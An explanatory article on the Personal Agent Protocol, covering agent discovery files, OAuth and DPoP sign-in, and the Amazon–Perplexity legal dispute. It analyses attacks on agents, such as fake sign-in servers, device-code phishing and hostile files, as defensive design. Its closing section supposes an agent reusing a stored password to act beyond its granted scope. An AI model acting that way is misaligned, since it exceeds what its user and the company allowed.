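# The Personal Agent Protocol: how personal AI agents sign in to companies and act for their users

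## Why personal agents need a way to sign in to companies

The Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, is an open standard for how personal agents and companies deal with each other. A personal agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for one person, such as returning a jacket, rebooking a flight or querying a bill. The protocol sets out how the agent finds a company, signs in on its user's behalf, receives limited permission and completes the task. Meta and Sierra, which builds customer-service agents for other companies, announced the protocol on 6 October 2026. Version 1.0 followed in mid-November.

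### What a personal agent does

Unlike a chatbot that explains how to return a jacket, a personal agent goes to the shop's website and returns it. Meta released its agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. According to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only*, Muse runs on a virtual machine, in effect its own computer in the cloud. It opens a web browser there and pays with a card number generated for each purchase. It asks the user before sending an email or spending money.

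OpenAI's personal agents are called Dots. They can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, using accounts the user has connected. The startup Instinct has a competing agent and also helped develop Poppy.

An agent can look up prices, opening hours and returns policies on public pages without signing in. But a customer's orders, bookings and bills are behind a login, and most errands worth delegating involve at least one of them.

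### Blocking the agent or letting it in as the customer

Before Poppy, the main options for a company that noticed a personal agent at its login page were to block the agent or let it sign in as the customer, usually with the customer's own password.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out when a parcel will arrive. The login that gives the agent the delivery date also lets it change the delivery address, place new orders on the saved card and read years of past purchases. The user agreed to none of that and has no setting to prevent it. Park (2026) puts this lack of consent and control at the centre of the case for the protocol in *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개*, a post on a Korean developers' forum. To shut the agent out again, the user generally has to change the password. The company also has a problem, because its records show the customer doing everything and it cannot easily tell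 which actions came from software.

Blocking has the opposite fault, because it stops the agent from doing even harmless things. It also works only as long as the company can recognise the agent. The protocol's own site, *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent*, describes companies trying to detect agents while agents try to avoid detection, and adds, "That doesn't serve anyone, and we don't think it can last." The site's publishers have a product to promote, but the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, described below, followed this pattern.

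The site uses a hotel as an example of the alternative. The hotel lets any agent search for rooms, lets an agent see a guest's reservations once the guest has signed in, and lets it book a room if the guest approves. These options all lie between a complete block and full access, and a hotel could adopt the first without the others. Users can also limit what an agent does. In Park's airline example, a passenger lets the agent see an itinerary but not change it.

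### Amazon's block of Muse

On 20 September 2026, twelve days after Muse came out, Amazon blocked it from shopping on Amazon.com. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, and had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from the assistant. Meta refused, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026). Kitson (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* that customers who then tried to use Muse on the site received an automatic message about continued unauthorised access. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

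When Amazon blocked Meta's Muse, it relied on its Conditions of Use, the contract that every customer accepts. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) explains why two more familiar tools didn't help. One is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists by name the automated visitors that should keep away. Muse had no name of its own to list. The other is the federal anti-hacking law, which Manic believes Amazon can no longer use after a court ruling in August.

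The dispute is commercial as well as technical. Bishop places the block within a wider fight over who controls the shopping experience, and the relationship with the customer, when software does the buying. A system of limited permissions could address some of Amazon's complaints about security and transparency, but it would not help a retailer that simply wants people to keep visiting its own pages. Shopify, whose software runs other merchants' online shops, took the opposite approach to Amazon. It joined the work on Poppy and, according to Sierra, now has every shop on its platform publish a Poppy file automatically.

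### What the court decided about Perplexity

The August ruling concerned a different agent, the optional AI Assistant in Comet, a web browser made by the AI search company Perplexity. The Assistant can shop on the user's instructions. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, reports that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise the company's AI products to use its store. It also reports that Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a distinctive "user-agent string", the label by which a browser identifies itself to a website, so Amazon could not pick it out and block it.

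Amazon sued on 4 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported the accusation as computer fraud, for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping on a real person's behalf. The claim rested on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US anti-hacking law, and on a similar Californian statute. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity:

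- intentionally accessed a computer
- did so without authorisation, or beyond what it had authorisation for
- obtained information from a protected computer by doing so
- caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction (a temporary ban that applies while a case continues) against Perplexity. The judge considered the question close but thought Perplexity needed Amazon's permission, even though Amazon's customers had given theirs.

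A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, lifted the ban on 4 August. Its reasoning turned on the word "access", and therefore on how Comet works. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the sequence:

1. Comet runs on the user's own computer and fetches a page from Amazon, as any browser would.
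2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions, for example to click on a particular item.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser on the user's computer.

Perplexity's servers never connect to Amazon's. The panel concluded that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. The Assistant itself could not be the intruder, because the statute applies to persons. "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person," the judges wrote (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The California claim failed for the same reason.

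The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a civil one, and the panel also worried that, on Amazon's reading, a shopper who used an agent might have committed a crime by helping Perplexity gain access. Courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused, and that rule counted against Amazon. The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Part of that evidence, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), was that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product.

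EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief supporting Perplexity's position, welcomed the decision as a check on large companies that use the anti-hacking law against makers of new tools. On 18 August, according to FindLaw, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. The court refused on 10 September and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon blocked Muse ten days later.

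### Why the ruling may not cover an agent in the cloud

The decision is narrow. It concerned a temporary ban, so the panel judged only who was likely to win on the evidence so far. It covered two anti-hacking statutes and left open claims in contract and tort. The panel added in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service, which it used against Muse.

The panel also tied its holding to the way the Assistant interacted with Amazon.com, and Muse works differently. Muse's browser runs on a machine in the cloud, which sends requests to Amazon without relaying them through the user's phone or laptop. Cooley's lawyers warn that agents which do not use the customer's computer as a relay "will pose greater risk", and Wilson Sonsini advise AI companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and other people's websites. The panel distinguished an earlier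 case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, partly because Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook's platform without first passing through a user's machine. In that respect, a cloud agent looks more like Power than like Comet. Manic's view that Amazon can no longer use the anti-hacking law therefore goes further than the panel did, at least for Muse.

Muse's defenders would have an argument too. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose comments follow McCarthy's article, cites the Cablevision case, about a video recorder that a cable company ran as a service for its customers. The court treated the customers as the ones who made the recordings, because they pressed the button. A cloud browser could similarly be described as equipment that a company hosts and a user operates. But Cablevision was a copyright case, and an agent that plans its own route through a website has much more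 discretion than a record button. Goldman expects courts to look closely at what each AI company does to help its users, with no clear line where the company becomes responsible.

Goldman asks whether Amazon might have a claim against the customer, under its terms of service or some other legal theory, if the customer is the one who accesses Amazon.

However the courts settle these points, their rulings can only assign responsibility for access that has already happened. The agent, the user and the company still need a technical arrangement that lets the agent see an order without also letting it cancel one.

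### How OAuth grants access to part of an account

Ordinary apps have had such an arrangement, called OAuth, for well over a decade, and many people have used it without knowing the name.

Suppose a travel app offers to check a user's calendar before it suggests flights. The calendar company has an API, an interface through which one program asks another for data or actions without going through web pages made for people. The app could send the API a request for all events between 3 and 10 May and receive a list of titles and times. Before it answers, the calendar company has to know that the user agrees. The crude solution would be for the user to type the calendar password into the travel app, which would then have the run of the account. OAuth works as follows:

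1. The travel app sends the user to the calendar company's own sign-in page, together with a list of the scopes it is requesting. A scope is a named permission, such as "see your events" or "add and delete events".
2. The user signs in on that page. The password goes to the calendar company, and the travel app never sees it.
3. The calendar company shows the user what the app has requested, and the user agrees or refuses.
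4. If the user agrees, the calendar company sends the app a one-time code, which the app exchanges for a token. The token is a string of characters that stands for this user's consent to this app, for these scopes.
5. The app includes the token with every request to the API. The calendar company's server checks the token, and then returns the events.

If an app has a token that only lets it see events and it tries to delete an event, the server rejects the request. These tokens usually expire quickly, so a stolen one soon stops working. Apps that need access for longer often hold a second credential, which they use to get new tokens. The user can also revoke the app's access on the calendar's settings page without changing their password.

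Sign-in under Poppy is similar, with a personal agent in place of the travel app and a shop in place of the calendar company. In draft 0.1, the user signs in on the company's own page through OAuth and chooses whether the agent may view the account, make changes, or both. The agent carries a short-lived session token during a visit, and signing in gives it access that lasts until the user or the company revokes it. Version 1.0 allows more specific permissions. An example in its specification has one scope for seeing orders and another for exchanging or returning items, each with a plain-language description for the user.

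Draft 0.1 also lets a company accept the customer's email address and password from the agent. The company still decides which scopes go with that type of sign-in, so the agent need not be able to do everything the customer can.

OAuth alone is not enough, because it usually assumes that an app's developers have already dealt with the company. The travel app's developers, for example, will have registered with the calendar company, read its documentation and written code for its API. But a personal agent may come across a shop for the first time when its user mentions a jacket. It then has to find out whether the shop accepts agents, where the sign-in page is, which scopes exist, and whether to use an API, the ordinary web pages or the shop's company agent (an AI system the shop runs to deal with customers). Agent makers could not practically settle all this with each company separately.

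### Sierra, Meta and the October announcement

Sierra came to this problem from the companies' side. Bret Taylor and Clay Bavor launched it publicly in February 2024. Taylor helped create Google Maps, was Facebook's chief technology officer and later co-chief executive of Salesforce, and sits on OpenAI's board, according to Sierra's published biography. *Bret Taylor’s Sierra launches AI bots to do customers’ bidding* (Hemmadi, 2024) noted that Taylor was also on Shopify's board at the time of the launch. Bavor had spent 18 years at Google. Sequoia Capital's *Sierra Co-Founder Clay Bavor on Making Customer-Facing AI Agents Delightful* recounts that Bavor started and led Google Labs there.

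Sierra builds AI agents for its clients rather than just selling them the tools. Explaining this choice to Fortune (2024), Bavor said people could buy the lumber and cushions themselves, but "most people just want to buy a couch". GV's *Sierra*, written by one of the company's investors, says its first product handled everyday requests such as returns, password resets and billing. On 30 October 2026, Sierra said its annual recurring revenue was more than $400 million.

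Returns and billing questions are also tasks that people give to personal agents. Sierra's company agents will therefore probably have more of their conversations with other software, and Sierra would benefit from a standard that gives company agents a defined role in those conversations. Meta's interest is at least as clear, since Amazon had blocked Muse from its store about two weeks before the announcement. These interests don't make the design bad, but they help explain why the two companies wrote it.

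On 6 October, Sierra announced a plan for the protocol, with partners that included Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. Dina (2026) summarised it that day in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*. An agent could begin as a guest, to check stock or read a returns policy. After signing in, the customer would choose whether to give it read-only or write access. A question asked as a guest and an order changed after sign-in would belong to the same session, the protocol's term for one continuous visit. The company would choose whether the agent worked through its website, its APIs or its own company agent. Payments were left for a future extension, an optional addition to the core rules. Dina also noted that Stripe and Shopify had already joined a rival protocol run by Visa.

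The specification itself came in stages:

- **6 October 2026:** Sierra and Meta announce the protocol and promise a first draft within the month.
- **9 October:** They publish draft 0.1. Sierra names 35 more design partners, its term for companies that help to shape or test the protocol. The independent tracker poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026) gives the same date for the draft.
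- **October to November:** Further drafts follow, among them version 0.4.
- **13 November:** Sierra announces version 1.0.
- **14 November:** The protocol's changelog gives this as the publication date of version 1.0.

The protocol went from first draft to version 1.0 in only five weeks. Park reports that the design partners spent those weeks trying the drafts on real websites, APIs and agents, and that their corrections went into the final text. Version 1.0 makes it easier for a company to start with the basic functions and add others later. It also gives companies more ways to guide agents and receive feedback from them. Finally, it introduces extensions for particular industries, starting with one for commerce that Shopify helped write.

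The speed caused problems for anyone who built early. Versions 0.4 and 1.0 are incompatible, and when Park looked at the files of three Shopify shops and the financial company Mercury on 17 November, all four still used 0.4. An agent built only for version 1.0 could not have used any of the four.

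## Publishing and reading the company's poppy.json file

Anyone can find out which version of Poppy a company uses, as Park did with those four, because the file containing the version number is public. Its address on every participating website is the company's domain followed by `/.well-known/poppy.json`, so an agent that has never dealt with a shop can check for the file without a search or prior arrangement. Meta's Muse looks for the file first on every site it visits, according to Sierra's announcement of version 1.0, which *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* summarises.

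The protocol's term for this stage is discovery. It happens before anyone signs in, and reading the file doesn't give the agent access to any account.

### The Manzanita Supply file in draft 0.1

Manzanita Supply is a fictional clothing shop that the Personal Agent Protocol website uses to illustrate draft 0.1. A customer tells a personal agent called Atlas that a Manzanita jacket keeps the rain out but isn't warm enough, and asks to return it. Atlas requests the shop's poppy.json and receives a short file in JSON, a text format made up of labelled values. It has these fields:

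- `protocol_version` is 0.1. Atlas needs this before it interprets anything else, because another version may arrange the same information differently.
- `organization` holds the shop's name and its domain, manzanitasupply.example. The name is whatever the publisher typed, so it proves nothing about who runs the site.
- `auth` covers signing in. Its `issuer` entry is the address of the server that signs customers in and issues tokens, in this case https://auth.manzanitasupply.example.
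- `direct`, inside `auth`, means that the customer signs in on the shop's own page. Two scopes go with it, one for reading and one for writing. Manzanita lists no other kind of sign-in, so Atlas has no reason to ask for the customer's password.
- `agent` explains how to reach Manzanita's company agent. Its one entry gives the type of conversation, which is Poppy's own, and the address to which Atlas should send messages.

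The file contains no returns policy and no list of APIs. Manzanita handles returns through its company agent, so Atlas has to ask that agent. Atlas can ask about the policy as a guest. The customer needs to sign in only when Manzanita has to look at the order.

### Finding and checking the sign-in server

Atlas has now identified the sign-in server, but it still needs two addresses on that server, one where it sends the customer and one where it exchanges a code for a token. The server publishes both in another file, the OAuth metadata.

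OAuth has a fixed place for this file too. *OAuth Public* (2026), a draft from the IETF, the standards body that maintains OAuth, describes how to find it. If the issuer's address has no path, like Manzanita's, the agent adds `/.well-known/oauth-authorization-server` to the end. If it has a path, as in https://auth.example.com/acmeinc, the agent inserts the same string before `/acmeinc`. Several companies can therefore share one sign-in host and still have separate metadata. The draft also requires a program to stop if the issuer's address breaks the format rules.

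In the Manzanita example, discovery then runs as follows:

1. Atlas fetches poppy.json from manzanitasupply.example and reads the issuer's address.
2. It fetches the OAuth metadata from that address.
3. It checks that the `issuer` in the metadata is the same as the `issuer` in poppy.json.
4. It checks that manzanitasupply.example appears in `poppy_domains`, a list in the metadata of the domains that the sign-in server works for.
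5. If both checks succeed, Atlas can use the addresses in the metadata for signing in, obtaining tokens and later revoking them.

If either check fails, Atlas should not start a sign-in.

### What the two checks prevent

The issuer check stops one sign-in server from passing itself off as another. Suppose a criminal runs a shop at bargain-boots.example, with its own sign-in server. The server's metadata names Manzanita's server as the issuer, but the address for exchanging codes belongs to the criminal. An agent that skips the check might save this metadata under Manzanita's name. The next time its user signed in to Manzanita, the agent would send the one-time code to the criminal. An agent that makes the check finds that the issuer is not the server it asked for metadata, and discards the metadata.

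The `poppy_domains` check protects against a false shop that uses a real company's sign-in server. Suppose a criminal registers manzanita-returns.example and publishes a poppy.json there with Manzanita's name and genuine issuer, but a false address for conversations. The issuer check succeeds because the sign-in server is real. Without the `poppy_domains` check, the customer would reach Manzanita's true sign-in page and approve the request. Atlas would then give the false shop its new access, along with whatever it knew about the customer and the order. But the genuine server's `poppy_domains` list contains only manzanitasupply.example, and the criminal cannot edit it. Atlas finds that manzanita-returns.example is missing from the list and stops.

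Manzanita's website must point to the sign-in server, and the sign-in server must point back to Manzanita's website. A criminal can create one of these links from a site they control, but needs access to Manzanita's own systems to create the other.

Services outside Poppy face a similar problem when they use an employee's email address to find the company's sign-in server. The user types that address, so it is not evidence that the server may vouch for everyone at that domain. *Issuer-to-Domain Authority Binding for OAuth* (Canning, 2026) proposes a comparable remedy, in which each sign-in server publishes a list of the email domains it claims authority over and the service checks that list.

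Poppy's two checks confirm that a website and a sign-in server belong together, but not that the website belongs to the company the user had in mind. They therefore won't catch an impostor who sets up both. The owner of manzanita-returns.example could run a sign-in server on the same domain, name it correctly as the issuer and list the false shop in `poppy_domains`, and all the details would agree. If Atlas started from that domain, it would send the customer to a false sign-in page, where the customer might type their Manzanita password.

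Much therefore depends on how the agent chose the domain. The domain in an old order confirmation is better evidence than a link in an unexpected message or an advertisement in search results. An agent could also show the user the domain before sign-in, instead of only the company's name. The checks also help little if an intruder breaks into the real shop's website and replaces its poppy.json, because the replacement could point customers to a new sign-in server that lists the shop's domain.

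### Reading a file that may be hostile

An agent has to read a company's file before it knows whether to trust the company, so the software that does the reading needs some protection of its own. Charles (2026), in *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11*, describes a toolkit from the software company Datalayer for building agents and company systems that follow draft 0.1. (The 0.11 is the toolkit's version number, not the protocol's.)

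The toolkit rejects any file in which the same field appears twice. Programs that read JSON handle duplicates differently, so if a file had two `issuer` entries, one part of an agent might check the first while another part used the second, which had not been checked. The toolkit also limits how many times a website can redirect the agent, how much data it can send and how long it can take. Without these limits, a website could keep an agent busy indefinitely.

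Agents that run in the cloud, as Muse does, face a further danger. Such an agent may share a private network with machines that outsiders cannot reach. A malicious poppy.json could list the address of one of those machines as the place to send messages, and the agent would then send them from inside the network. To prevent this, the toolkit looks up the numerical address behind each domain name and connects to that same address, so the site's owner cannot switch it after the agent has checked it. Several of these protections followed an independent review of the toolkit.

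Charles reports that the toolkit passes all 91 of its test cases, with the agent's software and the company's software each written in either Python or TypeScript. But Datalayer wrote both, so the result is better evidence that its own programs work together than that they would work with Muse or a company agent from Sierra.

### What a company decides to publish

A company can offer web pages, APIs, a company agent or a mixture. It can describe its APIs with OpenAPI, a standard format for listing the requests a program can make, or offer them through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data. It doesn't have to redesign an existing API to fit Poppy.

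The three examples on the Personal Agent Protocol website use different combinations of channels. Manzanita relies on its company agent for the jacket. An internet provider helps a customer whose connection keeps dropping through its website and an employee. For a flight delayed overnight, the airline uses its APIs, company agent and website. A company with a good API for a task has little reason to make agents hold a conversation about it, but a complaint with unusual circumstances may need a conversation.

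The company also decides which personal agents to admit. Manzanita's poppy.json file has no list of approved or banned agents, and any agent can read it. But an agent has to identify itself when it opens a session, and the company can turn it away then. This suits a company that wants to accept most agents and exclude a few.

A company can start small, for example by letting agents search its products without signing in, and add access to orders once it has seen how they behave. In draft 0.1, a company starts with a poppy.json file, the addresses for sessions and sign-in, and at least one interface that it wants agents to use. The file takes little work. In Charles's demonstration, a programmer creates a working company by supplying a name, a domain, two scopes and a note of which scope allows changes. But a real company must also connect its customer accounts and its company agent, and write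 code for each action that it lets agents perform.

For version 1.0, companies can install a set of instructions in AI coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex to help with the work, according to Park. They can also use a validator program to check their work against the specification. Shopify merchants don't need to write the file, because Shopify publishes it for them.

### How the file changed in version 1.0

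The version 1.0 specification includes an example file for a business called Example Company. Like Manzanita's file, it starts with the version, then the organisation, then sign-in, but it has more detail about permissions.

| | Manzanita Supply (draft 0.1) | Example Company (version 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Company details | Name and domain | Name, domain and the address of a logo |
| Scopes | Two: read and write | Four: see orders, change orders, use saved addresses, browse the website while signed in |
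| Where the scopes are | Under direct sign-in | Directly under `auth` |
| Explanation of each scope | None | A short description in plain language |
| Hints about each scope | None | Whether it allows changes, whether they can be undone, and whether it involves personal data |

Some of these differences may come from the examples rather than the rules. Manzanita might have chosen not to include a logo. But the scopes changed in structure as well as in number. Manzanita lists only their names, while Example Company also describes each one.

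The hints are for the agent's software and appear in a new field called `scope_hints`. Example Company marks its scope for exchanging and returning items as irreversible, and its scope for seeing orders as making no changes. An agent could use these hints to decide when to stop and ask its user. But companies write the hints themselves, so a careless or dishonest company could mark a risky permission as harmless.

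The logo may help a user recognise a company, but it adds no security, since an impostor can link to the same image.

A version 1.0 file can also contain the address of the company agent and a list of APIs in OpenAPI or MCP form, so a personal agent still learns from one file how to reach every part of the company.

### When the agent and the company use different versions

Lane (2026), in *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms*, counts four drafts in a month before version 1.0, so software written for one draft could be out of date within weeks. For example, a program that expects Manzanita's bare list of scopes could not handle Example Company's descriptions. Early developers could read on poppy.md on 11 October, two days after draft 0.1 was published, that the draft might still change before a stable release.

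An agent that supports only version 1.0 can download one of the version 0.4 files that Park found on 17 November at the three Shopify shops and Mercury. It should stop after reading the version number, because the two versions are incompatible. If it guessed at the rest of the file, it might misread a permission and ask the user to approve something different from what the company meant.

The agent can then treat the shop much as if it had no poppy.json. It can look at public pages, if the shop allows that, and tell its user that it can't sign in through Poppy. It could also sign in on the ordinary website with the user's password, but that would give it the unlimited access that the protocol is meant to replace.

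Agent makers would do better to support both versions and let the software choose by version number. Meta may have done this already. On 13 November, Sierra announced that Poppy was enabled for all Muse users. If Muse was using Poppy at the shops Park checked four days later, it must have been able to read version 0.4.

Supporting both versions is harder for companies, because the file has one fixed address and each example file has a single version number. A company that moves to 1.0 may therefore shut out agents that support only 0.4. Shopify can at least update its merchants' files centrally, while Mercury has to update its own.

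Four files are a small sample, and three of them came from the same platform. Park also looked only four days after Sierra announced version 1.0, when a delay in updating would have been normal. No one appears to have published a later check by early December. A developer can check whether a particular shop has moved to 1.0 by opening its poppy.json in a browser and reading the version number.

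## Starting a session and signing the customer in

Once a personal agent has read a company's poppy.json and checked the sign-in server, it can open a session. In draft 0.1, Atlas uses its credentials at Manzanita in this order:

1. Signed statements prove to Manzanita that the visitor is Atlas.
2. A session token lets Atlas ask questions as a guest.
3. If Manzanita has to look up the order, the customer signs in and chooses what Atlas may do.
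4. An account token preserves that access for later visits, until the customer or Manzanita revokes it.

### How the agent proves who it is

OAuth usually identifies apps by registering them, but a personal agent can't arrange this with every shop in advance. An earlier extension to OAuth let an app register itself automatically with a sign-in server it had never dealt with. *OAuth for open world ecosystems* explains that this wasn't enough because the server couldn't reliably check what the app claimed about itself, so a malicious app could register under a well-known brand's name.

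Draft 0.1 uses digital signatures instead. The agent has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. It can use the private key to compute a signature for a piece of text. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but can't produce a new one. If someone changes a single character of the text, the check fails.

The agent's statements are JSON Web Tokens, or JWTs. A signed JWT has a header that gives the signing method, a body of labelled values and a signature that covers both. The body usually includes the token's issuer, intended recipient and expiry time. The Datalayer toolkit that Charles describes produces two of these statements, a client assertion to identify the agent's software and a session assertion to open a session.

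A signature shows only that the sender has a certain key, so Manzanita also has to know whose key it is. *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), which describes a separate protocol for AI agents, solves this without registration by having the agent's maker publish a description of the agent and its public keys on the maker's own domain. Agents that use Poppy also have a description and a set of keys. If Manzanita gets Atlas's public key from the domain of Atlas's maker, an impostor that uses the name "Atlas" still can't forge Atlas's signature.

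Amazon had no such label for Perplexity's Assistant. With one, a company can admit one agent, refuse another and trace a complaint to the right maker. But the signature doesn't show that an agent is reliable, or that its user asked for this task. An agent that Manzanita turns away could also return to the public website disguised as an ordinary browser.

The damage from a stolen private key depends on how many users share it. If a maker used one key for everyone, a thief could pose as that agent anywhere. AAuth gives each running copy of an agent its own identifier and key. *PACT* (2026), a draft standard from April, similarly wants the caller to prove that it is a specific running program, and not just the application that launched it. (A rival to Poppy from the companies Decagon and Instinct has the same initials.)

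### A different user identifier for each company

Atlas may have thousands of users, so Manzanita needs to tell them apart. Under draft 0.1, the agent uses a different identifier for the same person at each company. OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard built on OAuth, includes a common recipe for such identifiers:

*identifier = hash(company's domain + user's account number + secret)*

A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, and nobody can practically recover the text from that string. With this recipe, a customer has the same identifier on every visit to Manzanita and a different one at an airline. Without the secret, the two companies can't work out that the identifiers belong to the same person.

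This protects guests more than signed-in customers. After sign-in, Manzanita knows the customer's email and delivery addresses. The airline probably has the same email address, and the two companies could compare records. The agent's maker can also see every company its users deal with, whatever identifiers it gives out.

The identifier doesn't sign anyone in. It can show Manzanita that the same Atlas user has returned, but not which Manzanita customer that is.

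### Opening a session as a guest

Atlas sends its signed statements to Manzanita's address for sessions. If Manzanita accepts them, it returns a session token, which is another JWT, signed by Manzanita. Every session starts with the customer signed out, so Atlas can ask whether the shop takes back a worn jacket or stocks a warmer one, but it can't see any orders.

Starting as a guest saves the customer trouble. If Manzanita doesn't take back worn jackets, Atlas can report that without asking the customer to sign in or gaining access to their account. If the customer does sign in, the same session continues, so Atlas doesn't have to explain the problem with the jacket again.

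Session tokens expire quickly, and Atlas renews its token if the task outlasts it. Any of Manzanita's servers can check a token's signature without consulting a central list of valid tokens. This makes checks fast but makes tokens harder to revoke.

### Tying the session token to the agent's key

Many tokens on the web are bearer tokens, which a server accepts from anyone who presents them. Ping Identity, which sells sign-in software, warns in its developer documentation that a thief can reuse a stolen token.

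To prevent this, draft 0.1 uses an OAuth extension called DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession. Manzanita ties the session token to a fingerprint of Atlas's public key. Atlas then adds a small JWT to each request, signed with the matching private key. Under the DPoP standard, this proof contains:

- the type of request, such as fetching or sending data
- the address to which the request is going
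- the time
- an identifier that no other proof has
- a hash of the session token.

Manzanita checks that the signature is valid, that the key matches the fingerprint and that the details match the request. It also keeps a list of recent proofs so it can reject any it has already accepted. Atlas therefore makes a new proof for every request, even when retrying one that failed.

If a company runs several servers, they have to share the list. Otherwise a thief could copy a proof that one server had accepted and present it to another. Datalayer's toolkit includes a shared list.

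Connections through MCP are an exception. There, draft 0.1 uses a bearer token that works only at the address of one MCP server.

### What a thief can do with a copied session token

Suppose Atlas's software writes a session token to a log file by mistake, and a thief copies it. The customer has signed in and allowed Atlas to see orders, and the token is valid for another eight minutes. The thief doesn't have Atlas's private key.

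- **Reading the token:** This works, because a signed JWT is normally not encrypted. The thief can see when it expires and perhaps the customer's identifier at Manzanita, which is no help in finding the same person at another company.
- **Adding a permission:** If the thief edits the token so that it also allows changes to orders, Manzanita's signature no longer matches.
- **Requesting the order:** Manzanita rejects the request because it has no proof.
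- **Making a new proof:** The thief can sign one with another key, but that key doesn't match the fingerprint.
- **Copying an old proof from Atlas:** Manzanita has already accepted that proof once and rejects it the second time. The proof is also valid for only one address, so the thief couldn't use it to request something else.

The thief learns a few details but never sees the order. If the stolen token had been for Manzanita's MCP server, the thief could have used it there for eight minutes, with whatever access it gave.

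DPoP's proof doesn't cover the contents of a message, so an attacker who could alter Atlas's requests on their way to Manzanita could change the delivery address for a replacement jacket and leave the proof in place. The ordinary encryption of web traffic should prevent this. AAuth instead uses HTTP Message Signatures, which can also cover the contents.

If the thief takes control of Atlas itself, DPoP is no defence. The thief can simply have Atlas sign new proofs.

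### Three ways to sign in

When Manzanita needs to see the order, Atlas asks the customer to sign in. Draft 0.1 has three methods, and each company decides which to offer.

| | Direct | Device | Mediated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the password | The company | The company | The agent's software, which passes it to the company |
| What the user does | Signs in on a company page that the agent opens | Opens the company's page separately and enters a code | Gives the agent the credentials, during the task or beforehand |
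| When a company might choose it | It has a good sign-in page and customers can open it | Customers use agents by voice or on a device without a browser | It identifies customers by simple details, or they can't easily use its sign-in page |

Manzanita offers only direct sign-in, which is ordinary OAuth. The customer signs in on the shop's own page, so direct sign-in works with whatever security the shop already has, such as passkeys or codes sent by text message. But the page has to open in the customer's own browser. If an agent like Muse opened it in its cloud browser and the customer typed the password there, the agent's maker could see the password. Datalayer leaves each agent's developer to handle passing the page to the customer's browser, so it is easy to get this step wrong.

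Direct sign-in also requires the customer to be available, so an agent that starts an errand overnight may have to wait until morning. As with any sign-in page, a convincing fake can still collect the password.

Device sign-in comes from televisions and other equipment on which typing a password is awkward. WorkOS, another maker of sign-in software, describes a version for agents that works like this:

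1. The company's server creates a six-digit code.
2. The agent shows the code to the user.
3. The user signs in on the company's page and types the code.
4. Meanwhile, the agent keeps asking the server whether the user has finished. Once the user has, the server gives the agent its token.

Criminals can abuse this method without a fake website. A criminal starts a sign-in on their own agent, receives a genuine code and sends it to a Manzanita customer with a message about a refund. If the customer enters it on Manzanita's real page, the criminal's agent gains access to the customer's account. The page can name the agent requesting access, but the name will look right if the criminal and the customer both use Atlas. Codes that expire within minutes and a clear warning on the page both help. The safest rule for users is to enter a code only if they have just asked their own agent to sign in.

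### Should an agent handle the user's password?

In mediated sign-in, the agent passes on whatever credentials the company requests, such as an email address and password. OAuth was meant to make this unnecessary, partly because an app that stored passwords exposed its users' accounts if someone broke into it.

OAuth 2.0 originally let an app exchange a user's password for a token, mainly to help older systems move to OAuth. Since January 2025, the IETF has told developers in its security guidance not to use this method. The IETF draft *OAuth Public* also criticizes the use of passwords in mail programs. A username and password is the only sign-in method that works across all mail programs, and the draft describes this as a serious security weakness.

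The Personal Agent Protocol website argues for letting companies start with the systems they have and decide how users sign in, but it doesn't argue specifically for bringing back password sharing, as Poppy's designers did. Sierra's purchase of Anon on 5 November 2026 gives some practical background. Anon helps AI agents sign in to websites and fill in forms. Mason (2026), in *Sierra acquires Anon*, writes that most of what people do online happens behind a login, on pages built for people and without an API. Agents that work on such pages already need some way to use a customer's credentials.

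If a company refuses those credentials under Poppy, some users will let their agents type them into the ordinary login page. With mediated sign-in, the company at least knows which agent is signing in, and it can issue a token with limited scopes instead of opening the whole account. The credentials may also be less sensitive than a password. Turkish Airlines lets agents retrieve a booking with its reference number and the passenger's surname, according to *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개*. Mediated sign-in could suit a lookup like this.

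Scopes limit what an agent can do with the token, but not what it can do with the customer's password. Suppose a shop lets agents that use mediated sign-in see orders but not change them. An agent that has kept the password can go to the shop's ordinary website, sign in as the customer and cancel an order. The limit works only if the agent respects it or the shop notices and blocks the second sign-in.

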